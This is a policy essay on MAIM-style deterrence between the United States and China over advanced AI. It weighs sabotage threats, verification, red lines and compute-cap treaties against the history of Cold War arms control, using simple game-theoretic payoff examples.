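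In the simplified version, either threats or verification could end the race. A threat of sabotage that lowered the payoff from racing by 0.43 would make pausing the better choice, even against a rival that raced. Inspections that raised each state's confidence in the other from 40% to 60% would also be enough without any threat. Threats have a clearer advantage when a laggard would race even if it knew that the leader had paused, because better information would not change its decision.

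#### Tan's preemption model

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much gloomier conclusion. "Preemption" in this paper, which Tan first posted in December 2025, means deploying AGI before a rival does and has nothing to do with striking first. The two states in the model are identical. The first to deploy takes nearly the whole prize if its AI is safe, but an unsafe AI harms both states equally, whoever deployed it. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

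deploying first: πV − (1 − π)D − I

letting the rival deploy first: −(1 − π)D

V is the value of the prize, π is the chance that the AI is safe, D is the harm each state suffers if it is unsafe, and I is the cost of deploying. Suppose V is 10, π is 50%, D is 20 and I is 1. Deploying first is worth −6, and letting the rival deploy first is worth −10. A rational state therefore deploys an AI that it expects to leave it worse off. If D rises to 200, the payoffs become −96 and −100, and the state still deploys. The harm from a catastrophe is part of both payoffs and cancels out, so increasing it does not deter either state.

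This result depends on the assumption that the rival will deploy if the state doesn't. If both waited, each would get 0, far better than −6. Tan makes the assumption deliberately, because the model describes a race already under way, while Roussel and colleagues let states choose whether to have one. In both models, a state does better by racing if it is certain its rival will race. The advantage in the table above is 0.43, however bad the catastrophe would be. Fear of catastrophe can therefore keep a mutual pause going but may not be able to start one.

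Tan's model also leaves out sabotage, which would give the state a third option, stopping its rival before either deployed. That option is a good theoretical argument for MAIM, provided sabotage works and does not start a war.

#### Other kinds of pressure

Fear of catastrophe has already brought the two governments to discuss AI. The Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported before the September summit that concern about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the leaders' agenda. The summit produced a channel for warnings and plans for further talks but no limits, so fear may be enough to start talks but not to secure an agreement on limits.

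A government that wants to push harder for a treaty has options besides sabotage. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will never accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual one. Washington already restricts China's access to chips and could offer to relax the restrictions in return for a treaty. This kind of pressure works more slowly than sabotage, but it damages no equipment and is easy to lift. Wagman (2026) thinks, in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, that a workable pact would need shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, but not trust between the two countries.

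### Whether openness would prevent mistaken attacks

Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a secretive and heavily fortified race would invite "panic and uncontrolled escalation". Openness would help with some false alarms, such as a suspicious building that turned out to serve chatbot customers.

Some other alarms would remain even after an inspection. Abecassis sets three conditions for a red line: a state must be unable to do the dangerous thing without crossing the line, other states must be able to monitor the line, and they must be able to communicate it clearly. Hendrycks and Khoja propose an intelligence recursion as the line, but this would be hard to monitor because AI abilities tend to advance together. A model designed to be a better programmer will probably be a better AI researcher too. Inspectors could examine every chip and training record at a site and still disagree about whether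 the project was dangerous. Arnold argues in AI Frontiers that rivals can't see enough of each other's projects, but this difficulty would remain even if they could see everything.

Abecassis also thinks that waiting until automated researchers are at work is "as late in the game as one could possibly react". Hendrycks and Khoja accept that their line might be too late. In that case, they say, openness would help states commit to an earlier line with a wider margin of safety. This is a sensible reply, but it means openness is valuable mainly as preparation for a different rule.

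The RAND researchers fear that constant scrutiny would be dangerous. In an essay Mazarr quotes, they write that each side would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia", and that the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge from many small steps, unevenly across fields, so there may never be one moment when an attack is clearly justified.

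#### Whether anyone would believe the threat

Mazarr and the other RAND researchers also doubt that the threat is credible. Without nuclear weapons, neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory. A state that finished its superintelligence quickly enough might be able to block the attack, so the threat could give it another reason to hurry.

Wildeford and Delaney point out that the attacker would also risk retaliation. The American nuclear posture review of 2018 said that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and a missile strike on a data center would be even more provocative. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over activity that looks harmless. But they add that a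 government might take the risk anyway, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, especially if the other side's AI were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion.

A threat that nobody believes could still cause a war, because a government could dismiss its rival's warnings for years and then suffer an attack when the rival panicked. This would be the worst outcome for MAIM, because the threat would have failed to deter and the rival would have carried it out.

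Delaney puts rough numbers on these doubts, using the case of an American lead:

- There is a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence.
- If so, there is a 60% chance that China would take action strong enough to delay American AI by at least six months.
- If that happened, there is a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war.

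Multiplying these estimates gives about a 25% chance that MAIM would work as its proponents describe. The estimates are one analyst's judgments, and Delaney treats them as largely independent. The 25% figure covers only the chance of a slowdown. Delaney thinks a lasting slowdown would depend on verification, because each side would otherwise feel pressure to break out first.

Doubts about whether threats of sabotage are credible weaken the case for MAIM as a deterrent. They also remove the first step towards a treaty, because a state won't admit inspectors to avoid an attack it doesn't expect.

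#### Belief in powerful AI

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash, examines what might tempt a state to go to war over AGI, either to secure its advantages or to deny them to a rival. Clark (2025), a co-founder of Anthropic, summarizes the paper's answer in the newsletter *Import AI 430*, writing that the race makes war more likely "if people believe in powerful AI". Clark sees a dilemma for policy advisers, because telling leaders what AI might do could increase the danger of war, but not telling them seems wrong too.

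Supporters of MAIM have less choice, because MAIM requires leaders on both sides to take superintelligence seriously. A rival that thinks it is science fiction can't deter a government from a bid for dominance. Delaney therefore lists raising China's concern about the race among the policies that a supporter of MAIM should favor. But leaders who take superintelligence seriously are also more tempted to launch a preventive attack. Openness would not always reduce the temptation, since accurate reports from a rival's laboratories might convince a skeptical leader that the danger was real.

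*Against racing to AGI* suggests that preventive war is especially plausible if a state cannot credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate others. A treaty with verified limits might help by making that promise less important, because the state would not have AGI.

Whether openness calms a race also depends on timing. Tan argues that verification would stabilize the early part of a race, because a government that knew its rival was years from success would have time to work on safety. Near the end, a trailing government that learned its rival was about to deploy might rush out an unsafe system of its own. Under MAIM it could also attack, and the attack would not be a mistake, because the evidence would be accurate. A treaty that relied on openness would therefore need to stop both projects well before this point.

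Tan proposes that the winner share the prize. In the earlier example, the state would no longer gain by going first if the loser received at least 40%. A treaty could promise such a share, but a state that dominated everyone else could refuse to hand it over.

#### Sabotage that nobody can trace

Wildeford and Delaney worry that advanced AI could disguise a cyberattack by imitating another country's methods. Such a disguise does little to weaken MAIM as a deterrent because, as Hendrycks and Khoja argue, a developer can fear sabotage without knowing who would carry it out.

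Untraceable sabotage would be a serious problem for a treaty meant to protect complying sites. Suppose a lawful training run failed a month after inspectors visited. The owner might not be able to tell whether a software fault, criminals or the treaty partner caused the failure. The partner could not prove its innocence without exposing its cyber operations, which no government would willingly do. So while years of successful covert sabotage could strengthen deterrence, they could also make it harder for both sides to believe a later promise to stop.

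### Whether vague red lines can become treaty terms

Hendrycks and Khoja regard exact red lines as only one of several ways to influence a rival's behavior, along with deliberate ambiguity and regular talks. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft that enter NATO airspace. Nobody has said exactly what such an aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, yet Russia would probably be more aggressive if it knew nobody would shoot. Hendrycks and Khoja think governments could start with ambiguous lines and clarify them in continuing discussions. They reject some lines, including "AGI", as too vague to be useful.

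They also compare ambiguous red lines with laws that require people to act "reasonably". Such laws constrain people, but courts decide what the word means in each case, and people can read earlier judgments. Two rival governments have no such court, so each would interpret an ambiguous line in its own favor, and the laboratories would not know which interpretation to follow.

Ambiguity can also be useful to the government that issues the threat. Suppose China had hinted that it would sabotage dangerously large American training runs, and American developers thought the limit might be anywhere between 10²⁵ and 10²⁷ FLOP. A cautious developer would stay below 10²⁵ FLOP. If China then announced a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, that developer could use ten times as much computation without risking sabotage. But a bold developer might already have planned a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP on the assumption that China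 was bluffing, and an exact limit would restrain it better. Whether China gained by announcing the limit would therefore depend on which kind of developer it faced.

A treaty needs limits that inspectors can check, and Hendrycks and Khoja's red line is too vague for that. It separates fully autonomous AI research from today's AI-assisted research, but a laboratory could employ one engineer to approve every experiment and say that its research was not fully autonomous. Negotiators could require a person to make some minimum share of the decisions. They would then have to define a decision, and inspectors would have to find out whether the person was really making it or just clicking a button.

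For this reason, negotiators are more likely to replace a vague red line than to refine it, perhaps with Abecassis's preferred line at chip-making or large data centers. The parties might still be trying to prevent an intelligence recursion, but they would do it by counting chips or FLOP. Earlier talks about red lines could help them agree on what they feared and how wide a safety margin they wanted, but those talks would not settle the treaty's numerical limits or make chips easier to count.

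A treaty could define a violation exactly and specify a minimum penalty, but leave open what else the other side might do. Developers would then know which training runs were legal, while a state thinking of cheating could not predict all the consequences. This uncertainty would preserve some of the caution that Hendrycks and Khoja value, but the response might come as a shock.

Ambiguity is not a decisive objection to MAIM as a deterrent, since a government can be cautious even when it does not know exactly what would provoke sabotage. But MAIM would leave most of the work of creating a treaty undone.

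### Who would judge a breach and decide the response

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that wary rivals would reject a voluntary halt unless they could "detect and deny" violations. Tan's work gives some support to the idea that ordinary penalties would be too weak. Tan considers requiring a developer to deposit a large sum with an independent custodian before deploying AGI, and to forfeit it for deploying without an independent safety certificate, even if no harm followed. In the earlier example, a state gains 4 by going first instead of letting its rival do so, so a certain loss of more than 4 would deter it. But if the prize were worth 100, the loss would have to exceed 49, and Tan concedes that a state expecting total dominance might rationally accept the loss.

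Preventing the violation from succeeding would avoid this problem. Abecassis distinguishes deterrence by denial, which persuades a state that its project will fail, from deterrence by punishment, which makes the state worse off even if the project succeeds. Sabotaging a training run is denial. So is an agreed shutdown, in which the accused state switches off the chips and inspectors confirm that they are off. Both could stop the project in time, but they differ in other ways:

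| | Sabotage under MAIM | Penalties agreed in a treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges | The threatened government alone | Inspectors or a joint body, although a government may reject their finding |
| What counts as a breach | A project that the government sees as an imminent threat | An act that the parties defined beforehand |
| When the accused can answer | Perhaps only after the attack, if it knows who attacked | Before the penalty, within a deadline |
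| Size of the response | The attacker's choice, with damage that may spread | A schedule of penalties |
| How it ends | When the attacker is satisfied or the conflict grows | When inspectors confirm that the breach is over |

In the earlier hypothetical case, a site exceeded its cap by 17%, or about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The treaty could impose a proportionate penalty by requiring the owner to give up twice that much computation, which would mean keeping the site's 75,000 chips off for about 13 days. A saboteur could hardly be so precise. Malicious software might miss most of the chips, or it might spread to a hospital's records on the same network. MAIM's escalation ladder is meant to keep responses proportionate, but the two governments may disagree about which rung an attack belongs on.

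Letting the owner answer first would catch many honest mistakes. The owner might show that a faulty meter had counted some chips twice, or that what looked like one training run was really two runs for separate models. If the chips stayed off during the hearing, the other side would lose nothing by waiting. Under MAIM, a warning before an attack would also give the owner time to copy the model elsewhere, so secrecy and speed matter much more to the attacker. A government that has planned for surprise attacks may be reluctant to give them up for a hearing.

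Hendrycks and Khoja could accept all this, because they say that the more stable forms of MAIM include verification and enforcement. But enforcement is agreed only if the state that might suffer it has consented. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, proposed a moratorium on frontier AI in *TIME* magazine in 2023. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement violated the moratorium, the signatories should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". The signatories would have agreed on this penalty among themselves, but for the country attacked it would be as unilateral as sabotage under MAIM.

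Consent is also hard to arrange between two equal powers. If a joint body needs both votes to find a violation, the accused can block the finding. The MIRI draft treaty avoids this in emergencies by letting a party with credible evidence attack and having the council review the attack afterwards. One government still makes the urgent decision, as under MAIM.

Negotiators could agree that a shutdown would start automatically after a second failed test and continue until both governments voted to end it, so that neither could prevent it by withholding its vote. The accused state could still refuse to switch off the chips. Its rival would then have to choose among economic pressure, resuming its own projects and sabotage. The rival would at least have a record of failed tests that both sides had agreed to treat as evidence, and the accused would have had a chance to explain them.

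## Whether mutual vulnerability gives way to agreed limits or keeps relations hostile

Governments that had threatened each other's AI projects for years would bring the tools and suspicions of those years to any treaty talks. A deterrence regime locks in threats if it increases what governments would lose by giving them up. Suppose, with invented figures, that a government would gain 6 from a treaty and lose 4 by giving up its threats. It should sign. If five years of MAIM raised the loss to 7, the government would refuse, and MAIM would have locked in the threats. If the loss stayed at 4 but an unrelated quarrel cut the gain to 3, the government would also refuse and the threats would continue, but MAIM would not be the reason.

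Agencies that prepare sabotage could make agreed limits harder to reach, because they could gain a stake in continuing that work. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to expand their ability to launch cyberattacks on AI projects, and they note that one unknown flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, a workplace messaging program, would be enough to spy on most AI companies. An agency that had collected such flaws would lose the use of them if developers secured their systems for a treaty. It would also have the expertise and the budget to argue that the treaty was dangerous.

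Governments could also come to regard inspectors as spies, as Iraq did. If each side knows that the other has plans to disable its data centers, an inspector's question about the cooling system seems like an attempt to choose targets.

Finally, each side could treat the other's attempts to protect itself as aggression. If one side buried a data center, the other would prepare a stronger attack, giving the first side good reason to bury another. Both would then have more to dismantle when talks began.

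The best available test is the relationship between the United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia. Each has been able to destroy the other since before 1972, while agreements between them have taken effect and later ended.

### From an agreed count to no treaty

SALT I relied on satellites and left the two sides without an agreed total for Soviet launchers. SALT II, which President Carter and Brezhnev signed in June 1979, added an agreed data base. The Soviet Union declared 1,398 launchers for ICBMs, 950 for submarine missiles and 156 heavy bombers, a total of 2,504. The treaty would have limited each side to 2,250 by the end of 1981, so the Soviet Union would have had to give up 254.

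Relations were already getting worse when Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan that December. Carter asked the Senate to postpone its vote on the treaty, and the vote never took place. Both governments said they would respect the limits anyway, and the United States did so until 1986. *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* (Egel and Vaynman, 2021) lists two Soviet violations: a new missile and the encryption of test data that the Soviet Union was supposed to leave readable.

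START, which the two countries signed in July 1991, went much further. It limited each side to 6,000 warheads, under the treaty's counting rules, on 1,600 missiles and bombers. The parties exchanged data every six months, told each other where their missiles were based, handed over recordings from missile tests and accepted a dozen kinds of on-site inspection. A major political change made this possible. According to Egel and Vaynman, Soviet leaders had feared openness partly because it might make their own citizens doubt the system, but in the mid-1980s they decided they needed less secrecy. The Soviet Union broke up five months after the signing, and START took effect in 1994.

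The United States left the ABM Treaty in June 2002 because officials wanted to build defenses against countries such as Iran and North Korea. Relations with Russia were fairly good at the time. The day after the withdrawal, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, a 1993 treaty that would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads. But three weeks earlier the two presidents had signed the Moscow Treaty, promising to cut deployed warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 each. Limits on offensive weapons outlasted the agreement to stay vulnerable, though the Moscow Treaty had no inspections.

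New START followed in 2010, during an attempt to repair relations. It lowered the limit to 1,550 deployed warheads and allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. The pandemic interrupted inspections in March 2020, and they never resumed. In February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation but said it would stay within the numerical limits.

The New START treaty expired on February 5, 2026. Moscow had offered to keep its main limits for a time, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reports that there were still no negotiations in December. At Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Putin promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but it has no timetable,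 and Putin said that their declaration had no ambitious goals, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

### Whether accepted vulnerability made the limits possible

A state is more willing to cut its weapons if it knows its rival won't build a defense against the rest. Suppose a surprise attack would destroy 90% of a country's warheads. If it started with 6,000, it would have 600 left, and the 200 interceptors that the ABM Treaty originally allowed could stop at most 200 of them. If it started with 1,550, it would have 155 left, and the same interceptors might stop them all. A limit on defenses therefore matters more as arsenals shrink. Supporters of nuclear disarmament made this argument for the ABM Treaty in the 1980s, as Maurer (2018) recounts in *The Purposes of Arms Control*.

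The reduction in warheads fits the argument, but its timing fits less well. According to Perkovich's *No Losers*, American and Soviet stockpiles once held about 31,000 and 40,000 warheads, and the United States and Russia now have roughly 4,000 each. But both sides added thousands of warheads to their long-range forces in the decade after they signed the ABM Treaty, and the deep cuts came only after Soviet policy changed. Mutual vulnerability may have made the cuts safe enough to consider, but it had existed for many years without producing them.

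Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) offers an explanation for such delays, arguing that domestic political change, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make an agreement possible by making a rival's future behavior less certain. States that had relied on informal understandings then hedge by signing agreements with light monitoring, while states that had expected deception take a calculated risk on agreements with intensive verification. The INF Treaty and START, which both followed Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power in 1985, look like examples of the calculated risk.

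Years of covert sabotage would probably teach two governments to expect deception. On Vaynman's account, a change of leadership might then lead them to accept the intrusive inspections that a compute cap needs. This gives supporters of MAIM some hope, but they would have to keep the standoff stable until such a change came. That could take many years, since Gorbachev took office 13 years after SALT I.

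The two governments would not have to become friendly first. Egel and Vaynman point out that rivals have signed agreements in bad times as well as good, and that the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the INF Treaty during a tense period. Soviet cheating did not prevent later treaties either. The Soviet Union had built a forbidden radar at Krasnoyarsk, and the two countries had not yet settled the dispute over it when they signed the INF Treaty.

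### Whether the competition ever stopped

On a less hopeful reading, the United States never accepted mutual vulnerability and used arms control to compete more effectively. The political scientist Brendan Green argues this in *The Revolution that Failed* (2020), a history of American nuclear policy from 1969 to 1979. In those years, American leaders kept investing in counterforce, the ability to destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons before it can use them. According to *H-Diplo Roundtable XXIII-11* (Talmadge, Cunningham and colleagues, 2021), Green thinks this was rational because new technology could make a secure force vulnerable, and even a small advantage might help in a crisis or reassure allies.

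Green argues that American leaders wanted treaties to cap the number of weapons because they doubted that Congress would pay to match Soviet production. They left quality mostly unrestricted because American technology was better. Some welcomed weapons that would be hard to limit. In a document Green found, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger told his British counterpart that "an attractive aspect" of cruise missiles was that they made verification harder.

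The ABM Treaty was partly a competitive move. According to Maurer, Nixon's defense secretary, Melvin Laird, and his deputy, David Packard, wanted to build missile defenses at 12 American sites. In August 1969 the Senate approved the first phase only because the vice president broke a 50–50 tie, and Laird and Packard concluded that Congress would not fund the rest soon. They therefore supported a treaty that would hold the Soviet Union to the same low level. Other officials, who thought missile defenses were inherently dangerous, supported the treaty because they hoped it would be permanent. Those who wanted an American advantage insisted on keeping the right to do research and to withdraw. By the late 1990s many who also wanted that advantage thought the technology was ready, and in December 2001 President George W. Bush announced the withdrawal.

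If the competition continued because leaders thought it was worthwhile, its persistence does not prove lock-in. The agencies' role is disputed. In the *Book Review Roundtable* that Mahnken introduced, the political scientist Scott Sagan argues that Green underrates the role of military planners. In 1974 the government ordered them to make it possible to spare major Soviet cities in a limited nuclear war, so that Moscow would have a reason to spare American ones. In the 1980s, officials discovered that the planners had defined "city" in a way that would have let an attack meant to spare the cities obliterate them all.

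Charles Glaser, who defends the theory that Green attacks, also thinks that Green underestimates the military's interests. In Talmadge and colleagues' summary of the exchange, Green replies that thousands of declassified documents contain little evidence that the military blocked arms control or forced counterforce on civilian leaders. Both could be right, since civilian leaders could choose to compete and still lose control of the details. Those details could matter a great deal for MAIM, because a president might order an agency to prepare attacks that would stop only a forbidden training run, and the agency might prepare attacks that would also shut down hospitals.

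Perkovich (2021), in *Nuclear Revolution Theory Survives Attack*, thinks Green criticizes a straw-man version of the theory. Sagan similarly notes that the theory's leading advocates were recommending a policy and knew that Washington had not adopted it. This weakens Green's case against the theorists, but his evidence of what governments did still counts against the idea that mutual vulnerability calms a rivalry by itself.

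Agencies can also benefit from the limits. Presidents usually need military leaders' support for a treaty, and Perkovich describes how they often win it by funding weapons that the treaty does not cover. In 1972 Senator Stuart Symington complained that officials were using the SALT talks to "sandbag the Congress" into spending more on arms. Similarly, a president might win the intelligence agencies' support for a compute cap in an AI treaty by funding more tools to break into data centers, which could make the next agreement harder to reach.

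#### Inspectors and protection

The fear that inspectors are spies did less damage under New START than in Iraq. American and Russian inspectors carried out 328 inspections under the treaty, many at bases their own country would have attacked in a war. Both sides had enough weapons at sea to retaliate even if inspections made a few bases easier to hit.

That tolerance broke down after attacks on the bases began. In his speech suspending New START, Putin said that the West was helping Ukraine strike the airfields of Russia's strategic bombers, and that it was absurd for Americans to ask to inspect them. He may have been looking for a pretext, since the suspension also put pressure on Washington over the war. But the complaint matters for MAIM, which expects governments to carry out some sabotage as well as threaten it. A government willing to admit inspectors from a country that could attack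 its data center might refuse them if that country had recently done so.

Disputes over protection have lasted longer. In 2018 Putin presented several new weapons, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile, as an answer to American missile defenses. The United States said those defenses were meant for much smaller arsenals. Perkovich attributes China's nuclear buildup partly to its wish for missiles that could survive an American attack, and American officials now feel pressure to build more weapons in response. This comes closest to locking in hostility, because each round of buildup leaves both sides with more weapons to bargain away. Still, the ABM Treaty limited missile defenses for 30 years, so rivals can sometimes agree on how much protection to allow.

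### How MAIM is supposed to end

Hendrycks and colleagues write that the standoff is "not meant to persist for decades". While it lasts, ordinary AI would make countries richer. Leaders would have more to gain from trade and more to lose from conflict, and relations might relax.

The states could then carry out an intelligence recursion together, which MAIM is meant to deter. They would move slowly, tolerate little risk, and agree on how to share the benefits. Several countries would supervise both the process and the resulting superintelligence.

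This is a more attractive goal than an endless standoff, but it is unclear how to reach it. Wealth could improve relations, but it could also make each country more dependent on data centers that the other was ready to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues also advise countries to make their own AI chips, because the West depends dangerously on Taiwan for them. That is a sensible way to protect the chip supply in case of war, but it would weaken one of the economic ties that are supposed to discourage war.

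The joint project would also need the verification of limits that MAIM can partly do without. Hendrycks and colleagues say that meaningful human inspection would greatly slow a recursion. If inspection held the joint project to twice the normal pace of research, and a secret project without inspectors ran at ten times the normal pace, the secret project would do five years of the joint project's work in one. Each government would want to keep its means of sabotage until it had proof that the other had no such project. It might also want to keep them as a veto over the joint project. The paper does not explain when or how governments would give up their means of sabotage.

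### Where AI differs from missiles

AI changes much faster than missiles did. SALT II came seven years after SALT I. With efficiency tripling yearly, a compute cap left unchanged for that long would eventually allow models that would have needed about 2,200 times the cap when it was set. The compromise behind the ABM Treaty also depended on slow progress, because the officials who saw it as a pause had to wait decades for better technology. Officials who saw an AI treaty the same way might want to leave after a year.

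Rapid change could also weaken lock-in. An agency's way into a data center may stop working when the owner replaces the chips or updates the software, so the agency has less of lasting value to defend. A three-year standoff would give it less time to build up influence than the Cold War gave the air force. But tools that quickly go out of date need constant replacement, and an agency could use this to justify a permanent budget.

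Another difference is that governments owned the missiles and could open a silo or leave it undefended, whereas companies own most of the leading AI data centers. A government therefore could not easily promise that the data centers would stay vulnerable.

AI companies' interests also differ from those of missile manufacturers. In Mahnken's roundtable, the historian Jayita Sarkar points out that firms making bombers and missiles often profited from an unstable nuclear balance. An AI company has little to gain from being a target, so it might lobby for a promise not to attack data centers. It would probably also lobby against a cap on training. The companies could therefore help end the threats without helping to establish limits.

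The United States and China are also far from equal in AI chips. According to Maurer, Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger concluded that the Soviet Union would accept only equal limits on missile defenses, although Laird and Packard had wanted four American sites for every Soviet one. By then the two arsenals were similar enough for equal limits to make sense. An equal cap on chips would require the United States to give up much more than China, while a freeze at present levels would keep China behind.

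Egel and Vaynman think negotiators should consider unequal terms. An AI treaty could let the United States keep more chips if it relaxed its export controls or accepted stricter inspections. One precedent is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which allowed the United States ten tons of battleship for every six of Japan's. In return, the United States agreed not to fortify its bases in the western Pacific, which gave Japan an advantage close to home. But the Japanese navy came to resent the ratio, and in 1934 Japan announced that it would leave the treaty.
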